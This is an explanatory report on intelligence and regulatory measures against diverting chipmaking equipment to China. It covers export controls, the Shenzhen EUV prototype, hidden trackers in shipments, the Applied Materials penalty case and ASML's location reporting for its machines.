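# Intelligence Measures Against the Diversion of Chipmaking Equipment: Trackers, Insiders and Used-Tool Monitoring

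## The equipment, the export controls and the measures proposed

Chipmaking equipment, which officials call semiconductor manufacturing equipment (SME), turns thin discs of silicon (wafers) into computer chips. A few companies in the United States, the Netherlands and Japan build most of it. The three governments restrict what those companies may send to China because the most advanced chips run artificial intelligence systems and modern weapons. Diversion means moving controlled goods to a user or place that the export rules forbid.

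Governments have relied mainly on licences, customer checks and lists of forbidden buyers to prevent the diversion of chipmaking equipment. From late 2025, legislators and commentators began to ask for measures closer to intelligence work, including location devices in machines, secret sources inside companies, rewards for informants, covert monitoring of the second-hand trade and sabotage of stolen designs. Much of the urgency came from a Reuters report, *Inside China's 'Manhattan Project' to rival Western chip power* (2025). According to the report, a laboratory in Shenzhen had built a prototype of the most tightly restricted machine with second-hand parts and the help of former engineers from the Dutch company ASML, the machine's only commercial maker.

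### What the machines do

A chip factory, or fab, builds chips up in layers and repeats much the same cycle for each layer. ASML's *Strategic report* for 2025 outlines the cycle. First, a machine deposits a thin film of material on the wafer, and another coats the film with light-sensitive photoresist. A lithography machine then shrinks the circuit pattern on a master copy, called the mask, and projects it onto the photoresist. Baking and developing fix the pattern, and an etching machine uses reactive gases to remove the material that the pattern leaves exposed. Sometimes the fab also bombards the wafer with ions to tune its electrical properties. Finally, it strips off the remaining photoresist and starts the next layer. Making a finished chip can take six months and hundreds of steps.

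Five toolmakers hold an estimated 80 to 85 percent of the market for this machinery, according to an October 2025 investigation by the US House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party (CCP). Applied Materials, an American company, sells machines for most steps except lithography. Lam Research, also American, specialises in deposition, etching and cleaning. Tokyo Electron of Japan also makes machines for these steps, as well as for coating and developing. KLA, the third American company, makes instruments that measure and inspect wafers. ASML, the fifth company, has about 83 percent of the lithography market. Canon and Nikon sell most of the remaining lithography machines, which are used for older kinds of chip.

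Lithography gets the most attention from export officials because it decides how small the structures on a chip can be. Engineers estimate the limit with the Rayleigh criterion:

CD = k₁ × λ / NA

CD, the critical dimension, is the smallest structure the machine can print. λ is the wavelength of the light. NA, the numerical aperture, measures how well the optics gather and focus that light, and k₁ stands for everything else that engineers can improve in the optics and the process.

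An EUV machine uses extreme ultraviolet light with a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres (nm, millionths of a millimetre). It fires lasers at droplets of molten tin 50,000 times a second, turning the tin into a plasma that emits the light. Mirrors then direct the light to the wafer. The standard model has an aperture of 0.33 and prints structures of 13 nm, according to ASML's *EUV lithography systems*, so its k₁ is about 0.32. An immersion DUV machine uses deep ultraviolet light of 193 nm and keeps a film of water between the lens and the wafer, which raises the aperture to 1.35. With the same k₁, it could print structures no smaller than about 45 nm in one exposure.

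Fabs get round part of that limit by exposing a layer more than once. They split a dense pattern over several masks and print the lines of one mask between the lines of another. Each pass adds a mask, more processing and another chance of misalignment, and an edge that lands slightly out of place can ruin the whole chip. Immersion machines can therefore make advanced chips, but slowly, at higher cost and with more rejects. The Select Committee credits an older immersion model, the NXT:1980i, with chips of the 7 nm generation, and three newer models with 5 nm and in some cases 3 nm. (Such figures are the industry's rough labels for a generation of chips, or "node". They are not measurements, which is why a machine that prints 13 nm structures can serve a 3 nm node.)

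The two types also differ in size, price and number. ASML's most advanced EUV machines are about the size of a school bus and weigh 180 tonnes, and Reuters gives their price as around $250 million. Immersion machines are smaller and cheaper. The 583 systems that ASML sold in 2024 averaged about $42 million, but this is only a rough guide because it mixes EUV machines with simple ones that use no water. EUV machines are also scarce. ASML sold 48 of them in 2025, according to its *Financial performance*, against 279 DUV machines of every type, so anyone who wanted to track each new EUV machine from the factory would have about one more to follow each week.

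Servicing keeps a machine dependent on its maker. In June 2026, ASML dismissed American suspicions that EUV technology had leaked, saying that its EUV machines need continual maintenance by its own employees, according to Techzine's *U.S. concerned about possible ASML EUV leak to China*. DUV machines need servicing too, and ASML has a repair centre in Beijing, but they can run for years under a second owner. About 95 percent of the systems that ASML sold over the past thirty years are still in use, many with a later owner.

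### The controls

The ban on EUV machines is the oldest and simplest restriction. In 2018 the United States began pressing the Dutch government to keep the machines out of China, and Fortune's *US widens chip controls, leans on Netherlands to stop fixing chipmaking machines* (2024) dates the ban to 2019. ASML told Reuters that no customer in China has ever bought one.

Limits on immersion machines came later and piecemeal. The United States introduced sweeping controls on advanced chip technology in 2022. In late 2023 the Dutch government restricted exports to China of the three newer immersion models, the NXT:2000i, 2050i and 2100i. For the older NXT:1970i and 1980i, the American rules required a licence only for shipments to certain advanced fabs. Chinese manufacturers adapted by nearly tripling their orders for the 1980i between 2023 and 2024, according to the Select Committee's figures,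 ostensibly for fabs that make less advanced chips. The European Union put immersion machines on its common control list in November 2025, though ASML already needed a Dutch licence to export them. Officials can grant such licences, so the requirement is weaker than a ban.

The US Entity List names organisations to which nobody may send controlled goods without a licence. The effect of a listing depends on how the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department office that writes and enforces US export controls, treats licence applications. BIS listed SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker, in December 2020, with a presumption of refusal only for equipment uniquely necessary for nodes of 10 nm and below. Between January 2021 and December 2024, one toolmaker applied for 196 licences to supply SMIC or its affiliates. BIS approved 110 and refused 22, and the rest were pending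 or had been returned without a decision.

Companies can also get around a list of named companies by buying through new ones. The Select Committee found signs that sales had moved from listed Chinese companies to newer ones in the same network, which BIS listed only later. In autumn 2025 BIS issued its Affiliates Rule, which extended the restrictions on a listed organisation to any company it owns by half or more. The US government then suspended the rule until 10 November 2026 as part of a trade agreement with China.

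The foreign direct product rule applies US export controls to goods that never enter the United States. Under the version that BIS introduced for chipmaking equipment in December 2024, a foreign machine can fall under US control if it contains a chip made with US technology or software. Practically every complex machine does. But BIS exempted 33 countries, including the Netherlands and Japan, which had adopted similar country-wide controls. A machine from a factory in Malaysia or Israel may therefore need an American licence where the equivalent shipment from the Netherlands needs only a Dutch one, or none. Some in Congress want to close that gap with the MATCH Act, which would bar ASML from selling or servicing chip machines in China, according to IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026). The Dutch government considers this unacceptable, as Stanciuc reported in *Netherlands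 calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable* (2026).

### How restricted capability reaches China

Chinese fabs acquired most of their foreign equipment lawfully. Chinese customers spent $38 billion with the five toolmakers in 2024, and the Select Committee stated that it did not accuse any of them of breaking the law. But much of the equipment is "node-agnostic", meaning that the same etching machine or NXT:1980i can serve a fab that makes 28 nm chips for cars or one that makes 7 nm processors for AI. A Chinese company that is not on the Entity List can legally buy such a machine. Diversion begins only if the machine then moves to a forbidden fab, or if the buyer starts to make chips that the rules do not allow. The Committee thinks that Chinese companies could be doing this with the 1980i, but it does not document any particular machine that moved.

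Rerouting through an intermediary is diversion from the start. A buyer who would never get a licence has another company, perhaps in a third country, place the order, and the toolmaker deals only with that company. A seller that knows or ought to know about the diversion can be liable, so enforcement depends largely on what the seller knew.

Used machines and parts are a separate route for diversion because the original maker may have no role in the sale. A fab that no longer needs a machine can sell it to a broker or let a bank auction it. Parts are harder to track than whole machines because a lens assembly or a control cabinet fits in a crate.

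The remaining route is through experienced engineers, who know which designs failed and what tolerances matter. Customs officers cannot search for that knowledge. Since 2019, China has recruited semiconductor specialists from abroad with signing bonuses that start at 3 million to 5 million yuan ($420,000 to $700,000).

### The Shenzhen prototype

The Shenzhen project drew on intermediaries, second-hand parts and people. Nearly everything outsiders know about it comes from Reuters, whose central claims rest on two anonymous sources with knowledge of the project. Other sources supplied some details. The Chinese authorities and Huawei, the electronics company the sources describe as the coordinator, did not respond to Reuters. ASML commented but neither confirmed nor denied that the machine exists.

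By this account, the team finished its prototype in early 2025. It fills almost an entire factory floor. The engineers tried and failed to match the compact size of ASML's machines, then built theirs many times larger to get more power. The prototype produces extreme ultraviolet light but had not produced a working chip when Reuters published its report in December 2025.

Optics are the main obstacle. ASML buys its mirrors from the German company Carl Zeiss, which needs months to make each set, and the Shenzhen team has struggled to obtain anything comparable. An institute of the Chinese Academy of Sciences in Changchun made the prototype operational by finding a way to feed the light into its optical system, but the optics still need much refinement. Jeff Koch, an analyst at the research firm SemiAnalysis who once worked for ASML, said the light source would have to be powerful enough, run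 reliably and produce little contamination. He had no doubt that this was feasible and thought it was only a matter of time.

The team salvages components from older ASML machines and buys others from ASML's suppliers through second-hand markets, sometimes using chains of intermediary companies to hide the final buyer. Two sources told Reuters that the prototype also contains export-restricted components from Nikon and Canon. Canon said it was unaware of such reports, and Nikon declined to comment. Around a hundred recent graduates take apart and reassemble components from EUV and DUV machines. A camera records each graduate's work, and those who succeed receive a bonus.

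The sources gave most of the credit to former ASML employees, many of them Chinese-born and recently retired, and said reverse-engineering would have been nearly impossible without them. One recruit received a signing bonus and an identity card in a false name, and once inside he recognised former colleagues who were also working under aliases. Huawei keeps its teams apart so that few employees know the scope of the work, and it restricts phone use for those on the more sensitive tasks. A foreign agency trying to learn about the project from an insider would face precautions designed to prevent such leaks.

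None of this required anyone to smuggle a complete EUV machine. ASML's denial in June 2026, quoted by Techzine, is also compatible with this account. The company says it has never shipped an EUV machine or any component specially designed for one to China, but a part that a supplier or former customer resold, perhaps twice, would not be an ASML shipment.

The Chinese government wants working chips from the prototype by 2028, but people close to the project consider 2030 more realistic. ASML had a working prototype in 2001 and did not get to commercial chips until 2019, though it had no finished example to copy. Outside specialists are more sceptical. In October 2026, Jo reported in *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide* that experts doubted whether China could develop a viable EUV machine within ten years. Jo was reporting on a light source from Langdao Silex, a Shanghai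 start-up, with an output of only 15 watts. Li (2026), in *China's 90%-localized EUV light source debuts at 15W*, put it three to five years from mass production. Two South Korean professors whom Jo interviewed suspected that such announcements are partly meant to attract funding or to persuade Washington that its controls are futile.

These forecasts conflict less than they seem to, because a laboratory machine could print a few working chips by 2030 and still be far from the output, reliability and yield that a fab needs. No such chips had been made as of August 2026, according to James (2026) in *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined*. By contrast, China began mass-producing its own immersion machines in 2026, according to a single source in The Straits Times' *China starts production of home-grown immersion deep ultraviolet chipmaking tools, source says* (2026). However, James puts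 Chinese lithography output at five machines a year, compared with ASML's 130.

### What the proposals ask for

The Select Committee made its recommendations two months before the Reuters report, so it was not reacting to Shenzhen. It mainly demanded much wider bans covering all of China, arguing that a machine is hard to divert within the country if nobody there is allowed to receive it. The five anti-diversion measures apply to whatever equipment remains legal to sell.

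BIS should automatically extend restrictions to every affiliate of a restricted Chinese fab, even if the ownership stake is less than half. It should make toolmakers sell only to the final user and inspect fabs routinely to verify that their machines make only permitted kinds of chip. It should require toolmakers to notify it about the equipment they export. It should also mandate location-tracking technology in "appropriate" equipment, so that toolmakers can continually verify where a machine is and report the location to BIS when they suspect a violation. Finally, it should pursue companies that plead ignorance because they supplied the Chinese user through a middleman in a third country.

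The Committee separately asked Congress for a programme to pay insiders, explicitly including those in China, who report serious export violations. It also wanted more money and staff for BIS and for the intelligence agencies that help BIS understand the challenges it faces. The Committee did not specify which machines are appropriate to track or how the tracking device should work.

André Brunel, an American attorney who writes on national security, went a good deal further in an undated opinion article that followed the Reuters report. The Netherlands and the European Union, argued Brunel, in *An Epic Failure and a Major Problem for NATO*, had failed so badly at export control that the NATO allies must turn to other means, and he called on the alliance's secretary general, Mark Rutte, to coordinate their intelligence capabilities. He offered five options:

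- placing intelligence assets inside ASML and key suppliers such as Zeiss;
- planting tracking devices in ASML's machines, as he says is already done with valuable AI chips;
- surveilling current and former ASML employees whom he calls "pro-Chinese", and preventing their departure for China;
- secretly monitoring the market for used ASML machines and preventing diversion to China;
- launching cyberattacks to corrupt the trade secrets that China has stolen from ASML.

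All of this takes up one sentence of the article. Brunel does not discuss which agency would act, under what law, or what the Dutch government would think of foreign agents in its most valuable technology company. He also overstates his source, writing that China can "soon" make chips to rival Nvidia's, whereas Reuters described a machine that had made no chips and might do so by 2030. The cyberattack option depends on there being stolen files somewhere on Chinese computers. Reuters did mention a 2019 court judgment against a former engineer accused of stealing ASML's secrets, but it did not link that case to Shenzhen, where the knowledge seems to have arrived largely in people's heads and in dismantled hardware. The article is still useful as a catalogue because Brunel openly names measures that other authors only hint at.

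### Secret intelligence, law enforcement and regulation

The proposals mix three kinds of government activity that have different purposes and rules. An intelligence agency works in secret to inform its government or to hinder an adversary, and it may never want to reveal what it learned. Police and export investigators gather evidence of a particular offence, generally under court supervision, and expect to present it at trial. A regulator such as BIS imposes public requirements on companies and can punish those that ignore them.

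A location device could belong to any of the three. If an intelligence service hid one in a new lithography machine without telling ASML, the operation would be espionage, and its discovery would damage the trust of every customer who owned a similar machine. If investigators put one in a suspect crate to see where it went, they would be gathering evidence about that shipment, and the toolmaker might well be helping them. The Select Committee wants a rule that requires toolmakers to build in a tracking function, which buyers can know about from the start. Brunel and the Committee both call for tracking, but they mean largely different things by it.

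Most of the measures on Brunel's list are secret intelligence work, and the attack on stolen designs would be sabotage. Police could put employees under surveillance if there were grounds to suspect a crime, but sympathy with China is not a crime, and stopping engineers from emigrating would require a separate law. Monitoring the used-tool market could involve anything from an undercover buyer to a public register of machines. The Committee's proposals are mostly regulation, along with rewards for whistleblowers who supply information to law enforcement. The rewards programme also overlaps with secret intelligence. If an engineer in Shenzhen sent BIS a delivery record in return for money, the Chinese authorities would quite possibly regard that whistleblower as a spy.

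## Hidden trackers in shipments

American investigators have hidden location devices in controlled exports for decades. The known examples involve aircraft parts and, more recently, AI chips. Whether the method would also work for chipmaking equipment depends on how that equipment differs from those goods.

### The precedent with AI chips

In August 2025 Reuters, citing two people with direct knowledge, reported that US authorities had secretly put trackers in shipments of advanced AI chips that they thought at high risk of diversion to China. Agents do this only with selected shipments already under investigation, according to *US embeds trackers in AI chip shipments to catch diversions to China*, in which The Citizen carried the Reuters report.

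Five other people involved in the trade in AI servers (the computers that hold the chips) knew of trackers in servers made by Dell and Super Micro. They said the trackers are usually in the packaging, but did not know who puts them there or where along the route. Two people described a 2024 shipment of Dell servers with large trackers on the boxes and smaller ones inside the packaging and the servers themselves. Another person had seen pictures and videos of resellers removing trackers, some of them about the size of a smartphone.

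The sources said BIS typically takes part, and the FBI and Homeland Security Investigations, which handles smuggling cases, may join in. None of the agencies commented. Dell said it was not aware of a government initiative to put trackers in its shipments, and Super Micro said it does not disclose its security practices. Nvidia declined to comment in that version of the report, but The Nation Thailand's *US embeds trackers in AI chip shipments to catch diversions to China* (2025) reports that the company denied installing secret tracking devices in its products. These replies do not contradict the sources, because agents could have added the devices after the servers left the factory.

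People who divert servers know about the trackers. Two of Reuters' sources, both resellers in China, said they regularly inspected diverted servers for them. An August 2025 affidavit supported charges against two Chinese nationals accused of illegally shipping AI chips worth tens of millions of dollars. It quotes a text message telling one of them to check some servers for a tracker: "you must look for it carefully". The message shows that smugglers worried about trackers, but not that those servers contained one.

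Reuters could not establish how often agents have used trackers on chips or when they began. The best-documented case of a tracker in a shipment dates from 1985. According to a court decision that Reuters reviewed, customs officers with a search warrant intercepted a crate from Hughes Aircraft at a Houston airport and installed a tracking device.

Trackers rarely appear in court papers from later chip cases. Operation Gatekeeper, an investigation of a smuggling network, led to the seizure of more than $50 million in Nvidia technology and cash, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *U.S. Authorities Shut Down Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network*. In *Criminal Complaint*, Fox (2025), a BIS agent on the case, describes under oath how investigators found about $30.3 million of that equipment. In May 2025 a logistics company's representative told them about pallets in a New Jersey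 warehouse. An undercover agent watched two workers there cover Nvidia's labels with those of "Sandkyan", apparently an invented brand. BIS then removed the goods, and the alleged smugglers concluded that the undercover agent had stolen them. They sent six inspectors to open every box and paid $1 million to get the goods back. BIS agents detained the shipment the next morning, as three trucks arrived to collect it.

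The same network had another 85 chips, worth about $663,000, in an office in Virginia. A cooperating employee sent investigators photographs of the boxes and, later, of the shipping document. Fox writes that agents "tracked" the chips from there to New Jersey but does not explain how. They may have used a hidden device, but they could have done it with just the shipping document or by following the truck. The affidavit leaves out some of what Fox knows, so the lack of any mention of trackers does not prove that there were none. Still, informants and an undercover agent account for nearly everything in it.

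In another case, the manufacturers Nvidia and Supermicro tipped off the authorities about an attempt to buy 750 servers for about $170 million in the names of companies in Thailand, according to The Daily Signal. No published account attributes a major seizure to trackers, though they may well have helped in cases that never became public.

### How a hidden tracker works

Agents choose which shipments to track based on tips, paperwork that does not match the goods, and the destination. The New Jersey network described its chips as "adapters" and left the export classification blank. It also used an exporter whose Colorado address was a co-working space where nobody had heard of the company. In October 2026 Malaysia intercepted AI servers falsely declared as electric components, according to Fortune's *Malaysia intercepted $12.2 million shipment of servers with AI chips* (2026). The Bureau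 of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) names Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil as destinations with a higher than normal risk of diversion for advanced chips.

With evidence like this, agents could often stop the shipment, but a seizure warns the buyer. In February 2025, BIS detained the first part of a $55.6 million order in Atlanta, and the man behind it changed his approach, The Wire China reported. If agents let a shipment continue with a tracker inside, they may find the next warehouse and buyer, but they risk losing the goods, which American agents can't seize once they are in China.

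Next, someone has to place the device. A manufacturer or freight company that is not under suspicion may agree to help, or agents may intercept the goods in transit, either with a judge's warrant or with only administrative approval. A tracker on the outside of a box is easy to install and has the clearest radio signal, but it is the easiest to find. A tracker inside the product stays with it longest, but installing it means opening the product.

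The tracker then works out its position, usually by comparing the arrival times of signals from several navigation satellites. Indoors, where those signals are weak, it may get a rougher position from nearby phone masts or wireless networks. It sends the position to the investigators over a mobile network or a satellite link.

Each report uses energy, so the battery limits how closely agents can follow a shipment. The life of the battery in days is roughly:

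T = E / (s + n × r)

A tracker's battery life in days is the energy in its battery divided by the energy it uses per day, both while idle and to send reports. Suppose a tracker has a battery like a smartphone's, with 54,000 joules, and uses 86 joules a day while idle and 60 for each report. (These figures are illustrative and do not describe a particular device.) If it reports every hour, the battery lasts about five weeks. If it reports once a day, the battery lasts about a year, but agents could miss a stop of several hours at a warehouse. The battery runs down sooner if the tracker keeps searching for a signal.

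A steel container or cabinet can also block both the satellite signals a tracker receives and its own transmissions, so a device may be silent for a whole voyage and report only when someone opens the doors. Mobile networks do not cover the open sea. A tracker can store its positions and send them later, but in China it would have to send them through a state-owned phone company or a satellite. Agents cannot tell whether a silent device is inside a container, has a flat battery or has been dismantled. A reported position may also be wrong, because false satellite signals can mislead a receiver. Thieves who steal data-centre hardware in transit already do this, according to Tom's Hardware's *Data center gear is being hijacked in transit*.

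Smugglers can also lose a tracker without looking for it. *Criminal Complaint* (O'Neill, 2025), by another BIS agent, describes how the New Jersey network hired crews to open boxes of chips and relabel them at several warehouses. Other people then repackaged the boxes. A tracker in the original packaging might have been thrown away in New Jersey while the chips went on to Hong Kong, though the agents would at least have learned the address of the warehouse. A tracker that stayed with the chips would still have worked despite false labels. That could have been useful with the 85 chips from Virginia, because the papers first named a company in Germany as the buyer and, within days, one in Taiwan.

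Finally, investigators have to turn the positions into evidence. The record shows only where the tracker was, so prosecutors must also show that it was still with the goods, for instance with photographs and serial numbers from the day of installation. They must also prove that the goods needed a licence and had none, and, for a criminal conviction, what the defendant knew. In the New Jersey case, the evidence of knowledge came mainly from chat messages. One participant asked the manager who supplied the inspectors to make sure they did not mention China, and the manager replied "Alright". A tracker could not have recorded this exchange, but its data could have contradicted a false story about where the chips were going.

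### Why chipmaking equipment is different

AI servers are finished, largely interchangeable products. A buyer can run one in any suitable data centre, and traders may resell it several times before it reaches its user. The manufacturer often has no reason to visit the site. Investigators therefore lack information about where servers end up, which a tracker can sometimes provide.

Chipmaking machines are shipped in pieces. Applied Materials sold SMIC ion implanters, which bombard wafers with ions. Each consisted of three or four main modules from Massachusetts, packed in multiple boxes, plus an outer enclosure and a loading unit from Singapore. Because the pieces came together only at the fab, a tracker in one crate would not have shown where the others were.

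The packaging of a chipmaking machine is a worse place to hide a tracker than the packaging of a server. Dust ruins chips, so fab workers leave the crates outside the cleanroom and wipe down whatever they bring in. A tracker in the crate would stay outside, and one stuck to the machine would probably not survive the cleaning. The inside of the machine is little better, because engineers open the panels, connect the modules and test the machine for weeks, and those who work for the toolmaker know what belongs there. An unexplained battery would attract attention. It might also contaminate the machine, which would be expensive.

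How much a tracker could add depends on what is in the crate.

A hidden tracker in a new machine would add little, because the toolmaker usually sends its own engineers to install the machine and so knows where it was delivered. Officials worry more that the machine will be moved a year or two later, when the tracker's battery is likely to be dead. A tracker could draw power from the machine instead, but the toolmaker would almost certainly have to help install it, and could just as well make tracking an official function of the product.

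Trackers are more promising for used machines because the original maker may have no part in the sale. If investigators hear that a broker is sending a lithography machine to a doubtful buyer in a third country, they could put trackers in several of its crates. A tracker's battery can easily last the days or weeks of the journey, and the machine needs enough crates that one of the trackers might go unnoticed. If the crates arrived in Shenzhen instead of the declared destination, that would be strong evidence of diversion. But investigators have to know about the sale before the crates leave, so they first need some way of watching the second-hand trade.

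Modules raise a different problem because they are shipped for many legitimate reasons. Applied Materials' site in South Korea, for instance, refurbished implanters for customers. A tracker could show that a valuable module had left its machine and crossed a border, but investigators would still need to find out why. Agents would also need many trackers. According to the BIS order discussed below, SMIC received 54 of the Massachusetts-built implanters in about fifteen months, which means between 162 and 216 main modules.

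Spare parts are the shipments most like AI chips, because they fit in one crate and can pass through several brokers. A tracker might lead investigators to the third or fourth broker, whose name appears on no export document. It might even reach a laboratory like the one in Shenzhen. Engineers there would soon find the tracker when they disassembled the part, but by then it might have sent the one location investigators wanted.

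Fabs buy replacement parts all the time, and agents can follow only a few of them. Many parts are also too delicate to unwrap. A lens or a vacuum component comes sealed in clean wrapping, and an agent who breaks the seal may spoil the part and alert the buyer. The tracker for such a part would have to go in the outer crate, which a broker may throw away at the first stop.

### The Applied Materials case

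The best-documented recent case about chipmaking equipment involved a manufacturer, Applied Materials, rather than smugglers. In February 2026 the company agreed to pay $252,500,300 for sending ion implanters to SMIC through South Korea without the required licences. The penalty was the maximum the law allowed and the second-highest the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had ever imposed, according to the bureau's *Applied Materials to Pay $252 Million Penalty to BIS* (2026).

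SMIC was a major customer of Applied Materials, having bought 180 machines for about $1.4 billion between 2016 and 2020. Applied Materials expected to lose $112 million to $150 million a year if it could no longer sell implanters to SMIC. In spring 2020, anticipating restrictions, its trade-compliance staff began discussing moving part of the production abroad. On 25 September the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) told the company it now needed a licence to send such equipment to SMIC. The next day a managing director told employees to go "into hyper drive" on South Korea, according to BIS's *Order Relating to Applied Materials Inc. and Applied Materials Korea* (2026). BIS put SMIC on the Entity List that December.

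Applied Materials used what it called a "dual-build" process for SMIC orders. Workers in Gloucester, Massachusetts, partly built the modules for each order and sent them to South Korea, usually with all the parts needed to finish them. The company's subsidiary there completed and tested most of the modules and shipped them on to China. Between March 2021 and June 2022, the company sent SMIC about $118.5 million worth of equipment for 54 implanters this way. BIS also charged two attempted shipments worth $3.9 million each, which brought the total to 56 violations and $126,250,150, and the penalty was exactly twice that sum.

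The company thought its route was lawful because its compliance staff reasoned that the work in South Korea "substantially transformed" the modules into foreign products, which would fall outside US export rules. The staff had set up automatic blocks on shipments to SMIC, but overrode them by hand whenever an order met their checklist. "Substantial transformation" is a test from customs law that the export rules do not use, and BIS ruled that the modules were American equipment throughout. Applied Materials admitted the conduct. The Justice Department and the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates financial markets, closed their related investigations, as Freifeld and Ward reported.

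Applied Materials would have learned nothing new from a tracker, because everyone involved in the sale knew the modules were going to SMIC. The company built the equipment because SMIC had ordered it, and in January 2021 its leaders promised SMIC's leaders that they would hurry the Korean shipments.

BIS, however, might have learned of the onward journey from a tracker. American exporters must file information about goods that leave the United States, but a shipment to the company's own Korean subsidiary could have looked routine, and the filing would not necessarily have shown where the goods went next. A tracker that transmitted first from South Korea and then from a SMIC fab would have given BIS a clear reason to ask why the equipment was there.

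BIS would probably not have got that far. Agents would have needed to suspect one of America's largest toolmakers of misusing its own subsidiary, and a tracker would have had to survive assembly and testing in South Korea. One kind of module stayed untouched in storage there, so a tracker might have survived if agents had been very lucky in their choice of crate. Even then, a tracker's position at SMIC would not have proved an offence, because Applied Materials was applying for licences to supply SMIC during the same period and shipping it other goods that it considered exempt. The offence depended on where the implanters counted as having been made, which BIS established using the company's internal documents and records of where the parts came from.

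The settlement therefore focuses on records. Applied Materials must complete two audits of its chipmaking equipment exports to China and transfers within the country. If it fails to complete the audits or pay the settlement, BIS can take away its export privileges.

A duty to report onward shipments from foreign subsidiaries might have alerted BIS in March 2021, when the first implanter left South Korea, without a hidden tracker. But the duty would have to cover all chipmaking equipment, wherever it was made. Under a rule limited to American equipment, Applied Materials might have reported nothing, because it believed these implanters were Korean.

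## Location reporting built into the machine

Unlike a hidden tracker, location reporting that a toolmaker builds into its product can run on the machine's power and last as long as the machine does. The buyer knows about it, so it is unlikely to lead investigators to an unknown broker. But it can alert the toolmaker to an unannounced move, or make the machine useless at its new address. Toolmakers can already detect a move in several ways, most of which they developed to keep machines running rather than to enforce export rules.

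### How a toolmaker can tell that a machine has moved

A fab loses a lot of money when a lithography machine stops, so the machine keeps records of its light source, pumps and other parts. Many fabs share some of these records with the toolmaker, whose engineers use them to diagnose faults. Because the records identify the machine, the toolmaker also learns that it was running on a particular customer's network at a particular time.

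If the records stop, the toolmaker can notice within minutes, but it does not know why. The fab may have cut the power for maintenance, changed its network settings or decided to share less data. If each of 300 machines drops off the network four times a year for innocent reasons, the toolmaker has to ask fabs about 1,200 interruptions a year, more than three a day. It can manage this with a few large customers who depend on it, but not with an owner who never connected the machine. A connection also does not prove where the machine is, because a company can route the traffic from one site through another.

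Motion sensors do not need a network. An accelerometer, which measures changes in speed, can register that someone has lifted, tilted or driven a machine. In principle, a computer could work out the new location by adding up all the movements, but small errors grow quickly:

position error ≈ ½ × b × t²

Here b is a constant error in the measured acceleration and t is the time since the journey began. With an error of 0.01 metres per second squared, about a thousandth of the pull of gravity, the calculated position would be wrong by about 65 kilometres after an hour. A motion sensor can therefore show that a machine has moved, but not where it went. The sensor also needs a battery for the journey, and it has to distinguish transport by truck from the shaking of an earthquake, which matters in Taiwan and Japan.

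A software licence can force a machine's owner to contact the toolmaker, though it cannot itself detect that the machine has moved. The control software runs only with a digital key that expires on a set date, and the toolmaker can ask where the machine is before issuing another. This works even if the machine is offline. However, a machine moved just after a renewal can run until the key expires, and the toolmaker may then issue a new key if the request comes in the original buyer's name.

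The toolmaker's service engineers provide the best evidence, because they can read the machine's serial number in person. They may also notice a neighbouring machine that should not be there. But nobody from the toolmaker is watching between visits, and an owner who uses an independent repair company may never see its engineers.

### The 2026 dispute over EUV machines in China

These methods became important in June 2026, when Bloomberg reported that US commerce secretary Howard Lutnick had told ASML's senior executives in a series of meetings that Washington believed an EUV machine could be operating in China (Gore-Langton, 2026, *ASML denies US accusation an advanced machine reached China*).

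ASML denied shipping an EUV machine or specially designed components to China, as Shah, Dey and Peverieri reported in *ASML denies selling EUV chipmaking tool to China after report of US concern*. The company said that 314 of its EUV machines were operating and 26 had been decommissioned, that none of these machines was in China, and that it detects any loss of connection.

ASML also argued that its EUV machines are so large, scarce and constantly serviced that it would be close to impossible to move one unnoticed, let alone run it. Some people in the industry found Lutnick's concern ridiculous for the same reasons. Liu (2026) pointed out in *How the ASML China EUV saga points to tougher reality* that the machines travel in large cargo planes and need extensive installation and calibration.

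American officials who spoke anonymously to Bloomberg said they had indications that ASML was not acting in good faith. They cited evidence about transport gear and components for EUV machines, but refused to show it because it was too sensitive. The Commerce Department did not answer repeated questions about whether it had proof that a machine was in China. Gore-Langton notes that the United States had voiced similar suspicions before, also without producing evidence, and that it was unclear why they had resurfaced.

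The Dutch foreign ministry initially said only that it enforces its licensing rules very strictly and intervenes where necessary. On 23 June Hoogeveen, a member of parliament for the right-wing party JA21, asked the government whether Washington had shared any evidence and whether there was reason to think the accusation might be well founded. The trade minister, Sjoerdsma, replied on 10 July that the authorities act when enforcement gives them cause to, and that this was not currently the case (*Beantwoording vragen van het lid Hoogeveen (JA21)*, Sjoerdsma, 2026). The minister would not say publicly what information, if any, other countries had shared, but agreed that unproven allegations and foreign pressure should not steer Dutch export controls.

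The officials who prepared this reply seem to have been unimpressed by the accusation. Their internal note dated a week earlier, the Ministerie van Buitenlandse Zaken's *Vragen aan R over het bericht dat de Verenigde Staten ASML beschuldigen* (2026), said the Bloomberg article shared rumours. Still, the government neither called the accusation false nor announced an investigation that might have settled it.

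The two sides were partly talking about different things. Lutnick was concerned about a complete machine, whereas the officials' undisclosed evidence was about equipment for moving one and parts that might go into one. If a special transport frame for EUV modules had turned up in China, investigators would have had good reason to ask how it got there, but the frame would not prove that a machine had come with it. Components would be serious in themselves, and would fit the Reuters account of the Shenzhen prototype better than a complete machine would.

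ASML's count is more specific than anything the American government has made public, but it comes from the company under suspicion. The count would be fairly easy to check. Ten inspectors, each seeing one machine per working day, could cover all 340 in about seven weeks, plus travel. They would need the consent of ASML's customers and several governments, and some of the 26 decommissioned machines may now be in pieces. Even so, an inspection would answer Lutnick's question about complete machines better than another exchange of statements.

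### Running machines, retired machines and loose modules

ASML's argument is convincing for a machine that is in use. The owner would have to stop and disconnect the machine before taking it apart, so ASML would know something had happened long before any part of it was shipped. ASML's engineers would also expect to see the machine at the next service visit, and a new owner would have to install and calibrate it without their help.

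The most likely way to evade location reporting would be with the current owner's help. Samsung, SK Hynix and TSMC all have EUV machines outside China and fabs without EUV in China, so a transfer might not involve an outside party or a broker. The owner could explain the lost connection by saying that the machine was in storage. But it would risk its relationship with ASML, the only company that can supply and maintain its other EUV machines, and the explanation would fail once ASML asked to see the stored machine.

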